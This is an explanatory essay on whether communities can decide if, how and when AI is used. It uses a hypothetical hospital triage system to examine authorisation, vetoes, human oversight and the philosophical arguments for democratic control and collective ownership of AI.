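# Self-determination and human control over AI: whether communities can decide if, how and when AI is used

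## What would it mean for a community to decide about AI?

Self-determination over AI is the idea that a community may decide for itself whether, when and on what conditions to use artificial intelligence in its common life. A community here means any group with shared institutions or a shared way of life that can reach a common decision, such as an Indigenous people, a town, a workforce or a nation. The idea draws on older law and philosophy about the self-determination of peoples, and groups with little else in common now apply it to AI. Rising Voices' *Who decides if and how AI is used?* (2026) describes a workshop in Chiapas, Mexico, in May 2026, where fifteen Mayan-language activists discussed it. In March 2026, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of trade unions in the United States, had asked for something similar on behalf of workers. Supporters usually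 add the condition that humans must stay in control and the AI must not act on its own.

### A hospital and three decisions

A hypothetical district hospital serves a market town and the villages around it, about 80,000 people. Residents elect a district council, the council appoints the hospital's board, and the board signs the contracts. The emergency department is overcrowded, and a company offers the board an AI system that ranks waiting patients by urgency. At present a triage nurse does this by talking to each patient, taking their pulse and blood pressure, and making a judgement. The new system would read the nurse's notes, the measurements and the patient's past records, and display the ranking on a screen.

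The district has to decide *if* the hospital may use AI for this purpose. This permission is called authorisation, and the district can refuse it, or grant it and later withdraw it. Authorisation covers a specific purpose, so permission to rank patients does not include permission to choose who goes home, which would need its own decision. The district also has to decide *how* the hospital may use AI, meaning the conditions. It might require advisory-only use, in which the system gives a ranking and a person takes every action, or forbid the company to copy patient records. The district also has to decide *when* use may begin. The hospital could start now, after a six-month trial, or after a moratorium, a temporary ban that leaves the final decision for later. It could also start now with permission that lasts only until the council withdraws it.

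A community can control one of the decisions about if, how and when AI is used without controlling the others. For example, if the health ministry has already bought an AI system for every hospital in the country and asks a district where to put the screens, the district decides only a small part of how the system is used.

Public statements about AI often claim a say over only some of *if*, *how* and *when*. The more than 900 people who signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) want humans to choose "how and whether" to delegate decisions to AI systems. The AFL-CIO institute, in a statement attached to the same declaration, wants workers to help shape "when and how" companies develop and deploy the technology. That phrase leaves out the *if*, although a few lines earlier the institute refuses to concede that adoption is inevitable. The Mayan activists raised all three. According to Rising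 Voices, they had not settled whether to feed their languages to AI models, they wanted limits on use and control kept in the communities, and they wanted time to pause and understand the technology before anyone ran workshops to promote it. *Towards Designing for Resilience* (2026), a study of an AI business-planning tool at a small business centre, states the *if* most plainly, saying that communities must be able to choose collectively not to adopt.

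### Self-determination, for one person and for a group

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines human autonomy as an effective capacity to form and act on one's own beliefs, values and goals, without undue outside influence and with meaningful options. Its definition of collective autonomy is nearly the same but applies to a group. Under that definition, a free vote may not be enough. If everything the district knows about the ranking system comes from the company's sales staff, the beliefs behind its vote may not really be its own.

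A person can make up her mind without a procedure, but the district has 80,000 residents and needs a rule for turning their opinions into one decision. Under any rule, some of them will lose. If one patient does not want software used in her case, the hospital can respect her refusal without changing anyone else's treatment, but if the whole district refuses, her neighbour who would have welcomed the system goes without it too. Collective self-determination means that a group shapes its common life by its own decisions rather than those of outsiders. It does not guarantee that each member can shape her own life, and the group's decision can conflict with what a member would choose for herself.

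Writers on technology tend to want both individual autonomy and collective agency. Marcucci and Verhulst, in *Advancing Agency*, base their proposal for "digital self-determination" on the two together. They want to fix what they call agency asymmetry, in which people and communities have little meaningful part in shaping the data and AI systems behind decisions about their lives. The International Network on Digital Self-Determination contrasts digital self-determination with "digital sovereignty", which stresses the state's control over infrastructure. In the hospital example, a nation could own every data centre on its soil while the district had no say over what appears on the triage screen.

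### What the law covers

In the Atlantic Charter of 1941, Roosevelt and Churchill declared their respect for the right of all peoples to choose their form of government. Article 1 of the UN Charter then made "equal rights and self-determination of peoples" a basis for friendly relations among nations. The two human rights covenants of 1966, one on civil and political rights and the other on economic, social and cultural rights, have the same first article. Under it, all peoples have the right of self-determination, which means they may choose their political status and "freely pursue their economic, social and cultural development".

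The Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 12* (1984) says that two treaties about individuals begin with a right of groups because states cannot effectively guarantee individual rights without it. The Committee, the expert body that monitors the first covenant, also concluded from the article that states should describe the constitutional and political processes through which peoples exercise the right in practice. States should also take positive steps to help peoples who have lost it, including peoples beyond their own borders. The Committee complained that many governments ignored the article in their reports or mentioned only their election laws.

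Neither the Charter article nor the covenant article mentions technology. How a society sorts patients is arguably part of its "social development", but that is an interpretation. The right also belongs to "peoples", a term with no settled legal definition. In *Reference re Secession of Quebec* (1998), an advisory opinion on whether Quebec could secede unilaterally, the Supreme Court of Canada called the term's meaning somewhat uncertain. It held that a people may be only part of a state's population, and mentioned a common language and culture as characteristics to consider. The court declined to say whether Quebecers are a people, because the answer would not have changed the result.

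By those criteria, the hospital's district and its nursing staff are almost certainly not peoples. Indigenous peoples have a stronger claim because the UN declaration on their rights reaffirms their self-determination, as the United Nations (2026) notes in discussing AI. A town or a workforce can use the reasoning of international law but probably can't claim the right itself. Its authority to refuse a ranking system has to come from a more local source, such as local government law, a labour agreement or ownership of the hospital.

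The Court was firmer on what the right contains. A people normally exercises *internal* self-determination, pursuing its political, economic, social and cultural development within an existing state. *External* self-determination, which can mean founding a new state, arises only in extreme cases. The judges named colonies, peoples under foreign occupation or similar subjugation and, with less certainty, groups whose state denies them meaningful access to government.

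Decisions about AI fall under internal self-determination, because a community can refuse a piece of software without seceding. But a community that decides within a state still has to live with the state's other members, and the Court's reasoning about Quebec is useful here. The Court held that a clear majority for secession on a clear question would create a duty to negotiate. The rest of Canada would not have to accept Quebec's terms, but it could not carry on as though nothing had happened. If the district refused a system that the national health service had adopted, one might argue by analogy that the ministry need not give way but does owe the district a serious answer. The analogy is loose, because the duty in the Canadian case came from Canada's own constitution.

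### Consulted, voting, vetoing, leaving

"The community had a say" can describe very different amounts of power. *Position: The Right to AI* (2025) measures this with Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of citizen participation", which runs from token consultation to real empowerment. For the hospital, four positions are enough.

When the board merely *consults* residents, they say what they think and the board may then do as it likes. A *vote* gives residents a part in the choice itself, though they may still lose and the result may not bind anyone. In the Quebec case, the Supreme Court of Canada observed that a referendum has no direct legal effect under the Canadian constitution, but deserves considerable weight because it lends legitimacy to what the government does next. A district referendum on the ranking system could easily be similar, in that the board could lawfully overrule the result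 but would be embarrassed to do so.

With a *veto*, the district can stop the system whatever the board and the ministry prefer. This is a lot of power, but the district can only use it to block this company's product, not to obtain a better one. A veto is also more useful if it still applies after launch, since a bad ranking system might take months to show its faults. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026), which grew out of a three-year collaboration with community organisations in Montréal on AI for public space, treats participation as authority to decide at set points in a project, rather than feedback afterwards. This includes being able to pause, revise or shut down a system once there is evidence of harm.

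*Leaving* works differently from the other three. A patient can go to another hospital, a nurse can resign, and the district can let the contract lapse. At its simplest, leaving requires no one's agreement, but it changes nothing for those who stay, and it requires somewhere to go. If the next emergency department is an hour's drive away, a patient with chest pain cannot realistically leave. The "hand in shaping" AI that the AFL-CIO institute wants for workers could mean consultation, a vote or a veto, and a union negotiator would want to know which of these it means.

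### A right to decide and the means to enforce it

Even a veto can have no effect in practice. In the Quebec opinion, the Supreme Court of Canada distinguished a people's right to act from its power to act. It was answering the argument that Quebec could secede in fact, whether or not the law allowed it. The judges replied that this might be true but had no bearing on the legal questions before them. As a statement of law, they added, the argument would mean that one may break the law if one can do so successfully.

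The same gap between legal right and practical control can occur at the hospital, in both directions. Suppose the council has the legal right to refuse the ranking function and does so, but the function arrives anyway in an update to the records software that the hospital rents, and nobody in the district knows how to turn it off. The council has the right to refuse but lacks *effective control*, the practical ability to carry out and enforce a decision. Now suppose the council said yes, over the objections of the nurses, who have no legal power to refuse. If every nurse ignores the rankings, they have no effect.

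*Self Determination in Article 1 as Claimable Right* explains that people have only limited means of enforcing self-determination through complaints under human rights treaties. Only the two UN human rights covenants and the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights proclaim the right.

### Models, agents and autonomous operation

What would the district be authorising? Bengio and colleagues define an AI *model* in their glossary as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or generating text. Developers mostly train today's models on data instead of writing out the rules. An AI *system* combines one or more models with the other parts needed for practical use. At the hospital, the model produces an urgency score for each patient, and the system adds the screen and the link to the records.

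An AI *agent* takes actions as well as producing answers, but *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition of the term. The leading companies emphasise different things. OpenAI's definition centres on accomplishing tasks independently for the user, and Anthropic's on language models that direct their own processes and use of tools. If a council banned "agents" without defining them, a company could argue that its product is not one. The broad definition in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) is sufficient here: a software system, built on one or more AI models, that operates in some environment and takes actions within it. Paging a doctor or assigning a bed is plainly such an action, while putting names in order on a screen is a borderline case.

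*Autonomous operation* means that the system chooses and carries out actions without human approval of each one. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They argue that developers can set this separately from capability, though people often assume that a more capable system must be more autonomous. For example, a very capable agent may have to consult its user before every step, while an agent whose only tool is a calculator may run unsupervised in the background all day.

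The hospital could install the same model in two ways. In one, the nurse reads the ranking and calls the next patient. In the other, the system calls the patient, pages the doctor and assigns the bed, and the nurse finds out afterwards. The scores are equally accurate in both, so a district that debated only accuracy would overlook whether the nurse or the system acts on the ranking, which is the condition that most changes what happens in the waiting room.

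### "A human is in control" and "the community decided"

Human control over an AI system does not by itself give a community a say in whether the system is used, though advocates of caution about AI often treat the two as one claim. Bengio and colleagues define a human *in the loop* as someone who reviews and approves a system's actions before they take effect. The definition does not specify who chose that person or who agreed to the system. *Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) expresses the difference as a formula, "SITL = HITL + Social Contract", meaning that society is in the loop only when there is both a human in the loop and an agreement among the people the system affects. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* also separates the two, listing human control under one heading and the demand for democratic support for decisions about AI's role in work and civic life under another.

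Confusing human oversight of AI with a community's decision about whether to use it causes problems. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and found that they assume, without examining it, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He also found that such policies lend legitimacy to faulty and controversial tools and let agencies and vendors escape accountability. He proposes instead that agencies should have to justify an algorithm and win democratic approval before adopting it. A promise that a nurse will monitor the algorithm would then no longer substitute for a public decision about whether to use it.

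Staff at the hospital might control an AI system that the community never decided to use. The director could sign the contract without telling the council, and residents could first read about the system in the local paper a year later. Humans would still be in control by any ordinary standard if the system only gave advice and the nurses understood it well, checked each ranking against the patient in front of them and overruled it several times a shift.

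A community can also decide to give up some human control. Suppose the council publishes the test results, holds three months of hearings and calls a referendum that it has promised to obey. Residents vote by a wide margin to let the system call patients and assign beds without human approval between midnight and six, when the hospital cannot find enough nurses.

The second district keeps its power to decide if residents can find out the next morning what the system did overnight and have someone switch it off, because they have then delegated a task they can take back. Otherwise, one could object that the district has voted that power away, since the hours residents set and their right to withdraw permission have no force, however fair the vote was. Nurses can control a system that no community chose, but a community that approves a system on conditions needs someone who can enforce them.

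## Why should the decision belong to communities?

The company knows the hospital's ranking system better than the district does, emergency doctors know more about triage, and many patients would rather choose their own care than have their neighbours vote on it. Anyone who wants the district to decide about the system therefore has to explain what would be missing from a good decision made by someone else. The five main arguments for the district justify different amounts of power, from a veto down to regulation that only holds the company to account.

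### Power over the shared terms of life

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, begins from power. In his sense, one agent has power over another when it can significantly affect the other's interests, options, beliefs or desires and the other cannot do the same in return. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Whoever shapes the shared terms on which people live has power over them.
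2. Unless that power in some sense expresses the group's own will, it is presumptively opposed to the group's self-determination.
3. Companies and officials now use AI to shape those terms.
4. Therefore their use of AI is presumptively objectionable unless the group has authorised it.

The objection is only presumptive, because Lazar does not think power is bad in itself and accepts that enough good can override the objection. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) adds that this holds only when nobody could achieve something comparably valuable by less objectionable means, and that even then there is something to regret.

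A full answer to the objection must show that power serves justified ends, follows proper procedures and is held by the right people. Lazar calls these the "what", "how" and "who" standards. Suppose the ranking system shortens waits for the sickest patients, treats like cases alike and lets patients contest their place in the queue. It could still fail the "who" standard, because someone at the company decided how to weigh the risk of overlooking a very ill patient against the harm of moving up many who could have waited. A nurse who misjudges this affects one shift, while the company's choice applies in every hospital that buys the product. Lazar makes a similar point about COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. The head of the company that sells it can influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions by preferring one definition of fairness to another.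 Previously, no individual could do that without going through legislatures or courts.

Lazar's main example comes from the Covid-19 pandemic. Phone apps were meant to find contacts whom a patient had forgotten or never known. They seemed likely to work best alongside human contact tracers, but this would have required a central database of who had met whom. The apps needed a Bluetooth protocol from Google and Apple to work well, and the two companies chose a decentralised design that could not help the human tracers. Lazar argues that the public health authorities of democracies should have made this choice, whether or not the companies balanced privacy and health correctly.

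In the hospital's case, this argument rules out a company deciding alone or a director signing the contract in secret. It gives no reason to prefer the district council to the health ministry, since both answer to voters, and in the contact-tracing example the rightful authority was national.

Lazar also compares authorisation to consent. People can withdraw either, and either can make an otherwise wrongful act permissible but is doubtful if the person giving it is uninformed. He imagines a town that deputises a hundred residents as litter constables, chosen at random by a computer, and keeps no record of who they are. When one of them orders a passer-by to pick up some litter, the passer-by cannot check the constable's authority and so, arguably, has no reason to obey. By the same reasoning, the council cannot properly authorise a ranking system while the company keeps the method secret.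 Lazar thinks a reasonably competent citizen should be able to establish that the people using the software have the right to do so and are following the rules, though he does not expect every resident to understand in detail how the software works.

The argument therefore supports letting representatives make a binding decision that they can later reverse, provided voters can remove them. It does not require a referendum, and it does not support a veto for a single patient or for the nurses.

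### Joint authorship

Lazar explains what is wrong with power that nobody granted, while Lovett and Zuehl, in *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, try to explain why self-government is good. Other philosophers, such as Anna Stilz, argue that self-government stops the state's coercion from making citizens unfree. Lovett and Zuehl think it also matters because it makes citizens joint authors of their common life. In their thought experiment, a reliable deity writes an algorithm that takes in a society's current conditions and produces perfectly just laws. If the society replaced its legislature with the algorithm, no citizen would have political power over any other, because all would be equally powerless. Lovett and Zuehl think the citizens would still have lost their joint authorship.

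Lovett and Zuehl argue that people can be joint authors of something that none of them controls. This is their reply to the objection that no citizen has control in a democracy either, since changing one resident's vote on the ranking system would almost certainly not have changed the result. They say a vote for the winning side is still one of the causes of the result. Two housemates who decide together to paint their house blue, and then do it, are both authors of its colour. Such a joint intention has three parts: each person aims at their doing the thing together, each has a plan to contribute that fits with the others' plans, and most are ready to do their part if they think enough of the others will.

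It is less clear that 80,000 people can have a joint intention about triage. A resident who voted against the system seems at best a weak joint author of it. Lovett and Zuehl accept that deep disagreement makes the good harder to achieve, but think citizens can still partly achieve it. They also think people miss out on it if they take no part in politics or take part in ignorance.

Lovett and Zuehl imagine a country that elects a right-wing party, where a foreign power would have staged a coup if the Communists had won. The voters got the party they chose, but Lovett and Zuehl think their joint authorship is impaired because they could not have put any other party in power. If the ministry would have installed the hospital's ranking system however the district voted, residents' joint authorship of a vote to accept it is impaired in the same way. Joint authorship is therefore a better argument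 for a veto than Lazar's, because residents fully author the decision to accept the system only if voting against it would have stopped it.

### The objection that existing institutions are enough

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that the call rests on weak grounds, because it does not answer any real demand for legitimacy, and that wider participation duplicates existing institutions. He also argues that participation uses resources in ways that lead to injustice, creates moral oversights of its own, and is the wrong response to the injustices its supporters care about. He would rather improve the democratic quality of administrative and executive bodies.

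The hospital example shows the appeal of leaving the decision to existing representatives. Residents already elect a council, which appoints the hospital's board. A citizens' assembly on triage would take several evenings, which a retired teacher can spare more easily than a cleaner who works nights, so the assembly might represent the district less well than the council does.

But Himmelreich objects to *extra* participation, so his argument does not count against the claim that the elected council, rather than the company, should decide. It also assumes that the existing bodies really do decide, and a board that receives the ranking function in a routine software update has not decided whether to use it. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply to sceptics more broadly in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, identifying eight arguments against democratising AI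 that seem plausible but that they consider misconceptions.

### Domination

A different argument comes from the republican theory of freedom, whose best-known living defender is the philosopher Philip Pettit. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) applies the theory to AI and quotes Pettit's definition of domination, under which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, at will and with impunity, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. This power makes the other party unfree even if it is never used. A slave whose kindly master never interferes is still a slave, and will probably try to keep the master happy.

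Hamilton's argument can be put in four steps:

1. People are unfree when someone can interfere in their choices at will and with impunity.
2. Companies that run AI systems can interfere in this way with what people see, think and do.
3. Neither users nor governments can reliably hold these companies to account.
4. Therefore people need countervailing power over the companies, which Pettit calls "antipower".

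Hamilton's evidence concerns advertising and social media. Research that Facebook facilitated showed that people posted more positive or negative material depending on what the company put in their feeds. In another example, a man shopping online for an engagement ring browses in private mode for fear that advertisements on a shared device will spoil the surprise. He has changed his behaviour to suit an algorithm he doesn't control, even though nobody has interfered with him. Hamilton acknowledges that recent research has eased some fears about social media radicalising its users, but replies that the companies' power makes people unfree even if the companies don't use it. This makes the argument hard to refute with evidence about harm, but also very broad, and Hamilton accepts that it could apply to television and newspapers too.

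Individuals can't easily stop using these products. Hamilton argues that avoiding data collection now means disconnecting almost entirely from the internet, even for work. People who do leave still live under politicians and laws chosen partly because of what other users saw in their feeds. Emergency patients have even less chance of opting out.

If the company could change the ranking rules remotely overnight with impunity, it would have a dominating power over patients on Pettit's definition, even if it never changed them. But the district could remove that impunity without refusing the system. The contract could require notice of every change and set penalties for secret ones, and patients could have a right of appeal to a doctor. Hamilton proposes similar remedies. He wants users to have more control and public institutions to hold developers accountable, and he says he does not seek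 to discourage the use of AI. Because the companies are multinational, he looks to bodies above the nation, modelled on the European Union, rather than to local bodies such as a district council. His argument therefore supports accountable regulation, and would support a district veto only if no regulator could hold the company accountable.

Non-domination can even be a reason to automate decisions. In "Rule by Automation", which Hamilton discusses, Sparks and Jayaram argue that algorithms may protect republican freedom better than officials do, because an algorithm has no will of its own, removes officials' discretion and is not affected by hunger. A triage nurse on a night shift, for example, has considerable discretion over patients in pain. Sparks and Jayaram attach conditions to their argument, including that citizens can contest the results.

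Lazar has a more basic doubt about the theory. He thinks it is neither feasible nor desirable to eliminate every possibility of interference. He would rather reduce the *risk* of wrongful interference and treat equality and self-determination as separate values.

In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) start from Iris Marion Young's view that justice includes people taking part in determining their actions and the conditions under which they act. From this they draw the more demanding conclusion that a group should govern an AI system democratically to the extent that the system shapes the group's actions. At the hospital, this gives the nurses a stronger claim than most residents, because the screen would reorder their work throughout every shift.

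### Technology as legislation

Langdon Winner's argument depends more than the previous ones on AI being a technology. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), he argues that technical systems, like laws, settle how people will work, travel and communicate for a long time. He concludes that people should give these systems the same careful attention as laws.

One of Winner's examples is the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s. It cuts the plants and shakes the fruit loose, so breeders produced tougher, less tasty tomatoes that could survive the handling. The machine saved roughly five to seven dollars a ton compared with picking by hand, but it cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large growers. The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while output rose. By the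 late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. No legislature had voted for growers to be driven out, and Winner does not think anyone plotted it.

Richard Sclove made this reasoning explicit in *Democracy and Technology* (1995). He argues that citizens should be able to help shape their society's basic circumstances. Technologies are part of those circumstances and profoundly affect them, so their design and use should be democratic. His opening example is Ibieca, a Spanish village that installed running water in the early 1970s. Families bought washing machines, the women stopped meeting at the public washbasin, and the village lost much of its social life along with the hard work of washing by hand. Few people would have voted against running water, but if the villagers had discussed it as they would a new law, they might have looked for another way to keep that social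 life.

AI increasingly has this background role, and *Position*, which proposes a "Right to AI", treats it as societal infrastructure. At the hospital, the analogy with legislation applies to how the system is designed as well as whether to buy it. Winner separates the yes-or-no choice about a technology from later choices about its design, which can matter as much. For example, when electronic sorters were later added to the tomato harvester, they again changed the balance of wealth and power in California agriculture. If the board says yes, it might then have to choose whether nurses see the ranking before or after they form their own view.

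Winner also holds that people have by far the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, before money, equipment and habit make the choice hard to change. Two years after installing the company's software, the hospital may have cut back its triage training and built its records around the product. So the argument supports a public debate and a vote by representatives before first use, with permission expiring on a set date unless they renew it. It does not support a veto for every affected group, because legislatures often pass laws over the objections of minorities.

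The objection that no law obliged any grower to buy a harvester is true, but a grower who kept picking by hand had to compete with others whose costs were lower. Winner worries more about another objection, the appeal to practical necessity. When someone argues for workers' rights or equality in running a large technical system, others answer, "Fine, but that's no way to run a railroad". Sometimes they are right. Winner thinks an atom bomb does require a rigid chain of command. In other systems, the hierarchy may suit the technology without being necessary to it. If the company told the board that the ranking works only when nurses always follow it, the board could ask for a trial in which nurses may depart from it.

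### The case for leaving it to individuals and markets

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, would reject the idea that a new technology needs a vote. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argues that people should be free to experiment with new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to restrict an invention must make a compelling case that it will do serious harm. He thinks society can deal with most problems later, if they arise. Nobody can list in advance all the benefits a ban would prevent, and Thierer argues that policy based on worst-case scenarios keeps the best outcomes from happening.

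This is persuasive for products that people can try and then stop using. A resident who asks a chatbot at home whether her chest pain is serious does not need the district's permission. Lazar, Winner and Sclove give her neighbours no good reason to stop her, though Hamilton's argument might justify regulating the chatbot's maker. Masley gives the liberal reason for caution in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* He describes a "homogenizing" kind of democracy whose supporters look for the majority's true values and push ideological minorities to go along with them.

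An emergency department is different because it has one queue. If half the patients want software to rank them and half want the nurse to do it, somebody must still decide who goes in next. Leaving the choice to the market means leaving it to whoever buys for the hospital. Thierer is still right that the district learns most by trying things. This counts against Winner as well, since people have the most freedom to choose when they know the least. A six-month trial partly addresses both points, as long as the hospital keeps enough trained nurses to go back to ranking patients without the software.

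### Local knowledge and better results

The most practical argument is that community involvement makes AI work better. Local people know things about their lives that outside designers don't, and systems that ignore this knowledge serve them worse, so local people should help decide what to build and how to use it. Murphy and Taylor (2023) argue in *To democratize or not to democratize AI?* that community-based strategies make AI more effective and less harmful for this reason, although they warn that it matters who participates and in which decisions. *A People's AI* (2026) also criticizes developers for creating AI applications with little regard for local conditions.

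At the hospital, a nurse might point out that seasonal farm workers have almost no past records, so a system that relies on them will tend to underrate these workers. A villager might explain that the only morning bus arrives at nine, and that the patients who come in at ten past have been ill since the night before. The company could take a long time to discover these things on its own.

But one can collect such knowledge by consulting people, without giving them a vote. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) examines two ways to argue from better results to actual democracy. The first argument is that people know what is good for them better than experts do, or are at least unlikely to disadvantage themselves. Its defenders have to account for cases in which voters seem to act against their own interests.

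The other is Condorcet's jury theorem. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and they judge independently, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. If each voter has a 60 per cent chance of being right, a majority of three is right about 65 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. But if each voter has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority of 101 is right about 2 per cent of the time. Steingrüber and Baum note that real electorates almost never meet the original assumptions. Residents who have all read the same company brochure, for example, are not judging independently. Weaker versions of the theorem exist, but they could also support a vote among experts.

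Wielinga and Buijsman identify a deeper problem. If the case for democracy rests on its results, democracy can be replaced by whatever gets better results. They cite Holm (2023), who argues that accuracy and fairness fully account for the legitimacy of algorithms in referral decisions. On that view, a panel of emergency doctors and statisticians with a better record than the district should decide instead.

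The doctors' expertise covers only part of the question. They can measure how often the system misses a heart attack, but they have no special authority on how much longer a hundred people with sprains should wait to prevent one miss, because that is a question of values. An essay from Publix says more generally that good collective decisions about AI also need value-based input from people who represent the public interest.

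People also seem to care about having a say for its own sake. Wielinga and Buijsman describe a 2019 study by Lee and colleagues of an algorithm that divided goods among members of a group. Participants thought the algorithm was fairer when they could try other divisions, discuss them and depart from its recommendation, even though 80 per cent of the groups changed nothing. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not have this effect. The result is suggestive, but Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that the participants may simply have discovered that the algorithm's division was already the best available.

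By itself, the argument from local knowledge supports serious consultation and local testing. It supports a vote only where voting leads to better decisions than expert judgement, and it does not justify a veto when the evidence favours the AI system.

### The patients whom a refusal would harm

Suppose a careful trial found that the system would catch two patients a month whom the nurses would have left waiting too long. If the district refused it anyway, some of those patients would suffer or die. They might have voted for the system, or been too ill to vote. The district would have used its power over them, just as the company would have used its own.

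The philosophers discussed here can all accept this. Lazar allows that a good enough result can override the objection to unauthorised power when there is no less objectionable way to achieve it. Lovett and Zuehl are open to the view that self-government is regrettable when people use it to make bad decisions. Having a right to decide does not justify a bad decision, and a district that refuses a system with proven benefits owes the affected patients another way to get those benefits, such as hiring more nurses.

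Politics may make this harder than it sounds. When an AI system ranks a patient too low, that patient can be identified, and the family may sue. But usually no one, including the relatives, can identify a patient who would have been saved by a system the community refused.

### Can an AI's built-in rules coerce people?

Some of the decisions that matter to the district will be built into the system before the hospital buys it. *Alignment* is the work of making an AI system act on chosen values or rules. Steingrüber and Baum ask whether experts in ethics or the people affected should choose those values or rules. They think the most promising non-instrumental argument for letting the people affected choose is that built-in rules might otherwise coerce users illegitimately. For example, a self-driving car that won't exceed a certain speed makes the passenger travel slower without ordering them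 to slow down. If this is coercion, the coercer is whoever set the rule. For the argument to work, supporters of democratic choice must prove four claims.

This argument works only if built-in rules can coerce people. Steingrüber and Baum say that depends on what alternatives people have. An AI assistant that refuses to buy meat does not coerce anyone who can easily use another assistant or go to the shop, any more than a vegan supermarket does. It could coerce people if it became the standard way of shopping, in law or in practice. The claim of coercion looks fairly strong when a hospital's system will not let a nurse move a patient up the queue by more than one place, because the nurse cannot switch to a rival product in the middle of a shift and the patient cannot switch hospitals.

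Democrats also have to show that the coercion would be unjustified. They can say that coercion is wrong unless someone justifies it, and that nobody is certain enough about ethics to prove that a given rule is correct. Steingrüber and Baum see a tension here, since people who are so uncertain about ethics need to explain how they know that coercion is wrong. Experts might also have a method for acting under moral uncertainty. One such rule is to maximise *expected choiceworthiness*. For each option, one multiplies the score that each moral theory gives it by the probability that the theory is right, and adds the results:

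EC(option) = p₁ × score₁ + p₂ × score₂ + …

Suppose one ethical theory has a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3. Option A scores 10 under the first and 0 under the second, for a weighted total of 7. Option B scores 8 and 9, for a weighted total of 8.3, so the rule selects B even though A scores higher under the more probable theory. This is a sensible way to avoid options that are terrible under one theory. But someone has to supply the probabilities and put the theories' scores on one scale, and residents could reasonably ask why that person should be an ethicist.

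The third claim is that a democratic procedure would justify the coercion. Any such procedure already relies on moral assumptions, such as that votes should be equal, which some of the people affected may reject. People may also agree on too little. The whole district may accept "treat the sickest first", but that principle doesn't settle whether a feverish child goes before an elderly man who seems slightly confused. Somebody has to decide the rest, which raises the worry about coercion again.

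Finally, advocates of democratic control must show that rule by experts could not avoid illegitimate coercion. Steingrüber and Baum doubt that they can, because experts could ensure that several AI systems with different values are always available. This argument works for shopping assistants but not for the hospital, where the nearest alternative is an hour's drive away. The case for democratic control is therefore strongest where people cannot go elsewhere. Steingrüber and Baum favour combining expert judgement with public participation, at least for some uses, with safeguards against monopolies and against AI systems that all have the same values.

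### Owning the AI

The powers considered so far let a community refuse, limit or withdraw a system that somebody else owns, but they don't let it obtain a better one. *Collective ownership of AI* (Furendal, 2024) examines collective ownership as a stronger remedy, since under private ownership citizens can only react to companies' decisions or try to limit them.

Collective ownership can range from mild to radical. A government could fund AI research on the scale of the Apollo programme, or offer prizes for models that everyone may use. It could provide a "public option", a guaranteed service at a reasonable fixed price, alongside private products. Public investment funds could buy shares in AI companies, employees could own the companies, or the state could nationalise them. For the hospital, the most likely version is a triage system that the national health service builds and owns.

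Furendal gives two arguments from justice. The first is that AI companies train their models on what amounts to a shared cultural inheritance, so they owe the public a share of the gains. He accepts that this justifies compensation but not necessarily a change of owner, because taxes or a basic income might be enough. The second is that automation may weaken the welfare state, which depends heavily on taxing wages. He thinks new taxes could work here too, though people may find dividends from something they own easier to accept than redistribution.

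His arguments from democracy are more relevant to self-determination. If people should have a say in decisions that apply to them, he suggests, it may not be enough for them to influence AI companies indirectly through the law. Following the political scientist Robert Dahl, he notes that whatever justifies democracy in the state may also justify it in firms. His strongest argument is that AI companies could become powerful enough to defeat regulation, by lobbying or by making some policies too expensive to consider. In that case regulation would not solve the problem, but public ownership might. AI development is already concentrated in industry, which released 108 models in 2023 while universities released 28. This is partly because training costs had risen from about $900 for Google's original Transformer in 2017 to an estimated $190 million for its Gemini Ultra.

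There are two main objections. One is that data are not like land, because a company that copies the internet leaves it there for others. Furendal replies that the first companies had a uniquely cheap opportunity, since AI-written text is now filling the internet and models may deteriorate if developers train them on it. That reply is weaker now that developers routinely train models on other models' output. The other objection is that public ownership would slow innovation. Furendal points out that private research already depends on public science, and argues that the right speed of progress should be decided democratically. This may be true, but people waiting for a medical treatment would still have reason to worry about delays.

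Ownership does not guarantee control either. Shareholders own companies, but managers run them, and a small political elite could capture a state-owned AI developer. It also matters who the owners are. If the health service owned the triage system, the ministry would gain more power over it than the district would. Furendal observes that nationalising Silicon Valley's largest companies might empower Americans but would leave most of the world's population without any influence over those companies.

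## Which community should decide, and what limits its authority?

In the hospital example, the district now decides because its residents elect the council that appoints the board, but other groups could also claim the decision. The nurses would work with the ranking all day, people who live just outside the district use the same emergency department, and the health ministry answers to the whole nation. Each group could hold a fair vote and reach a different result. Arrhenius argues in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* that a democratic method is not enough, because the group that uses it also has to be the right one.

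### Why a vote cannot settle who may vote

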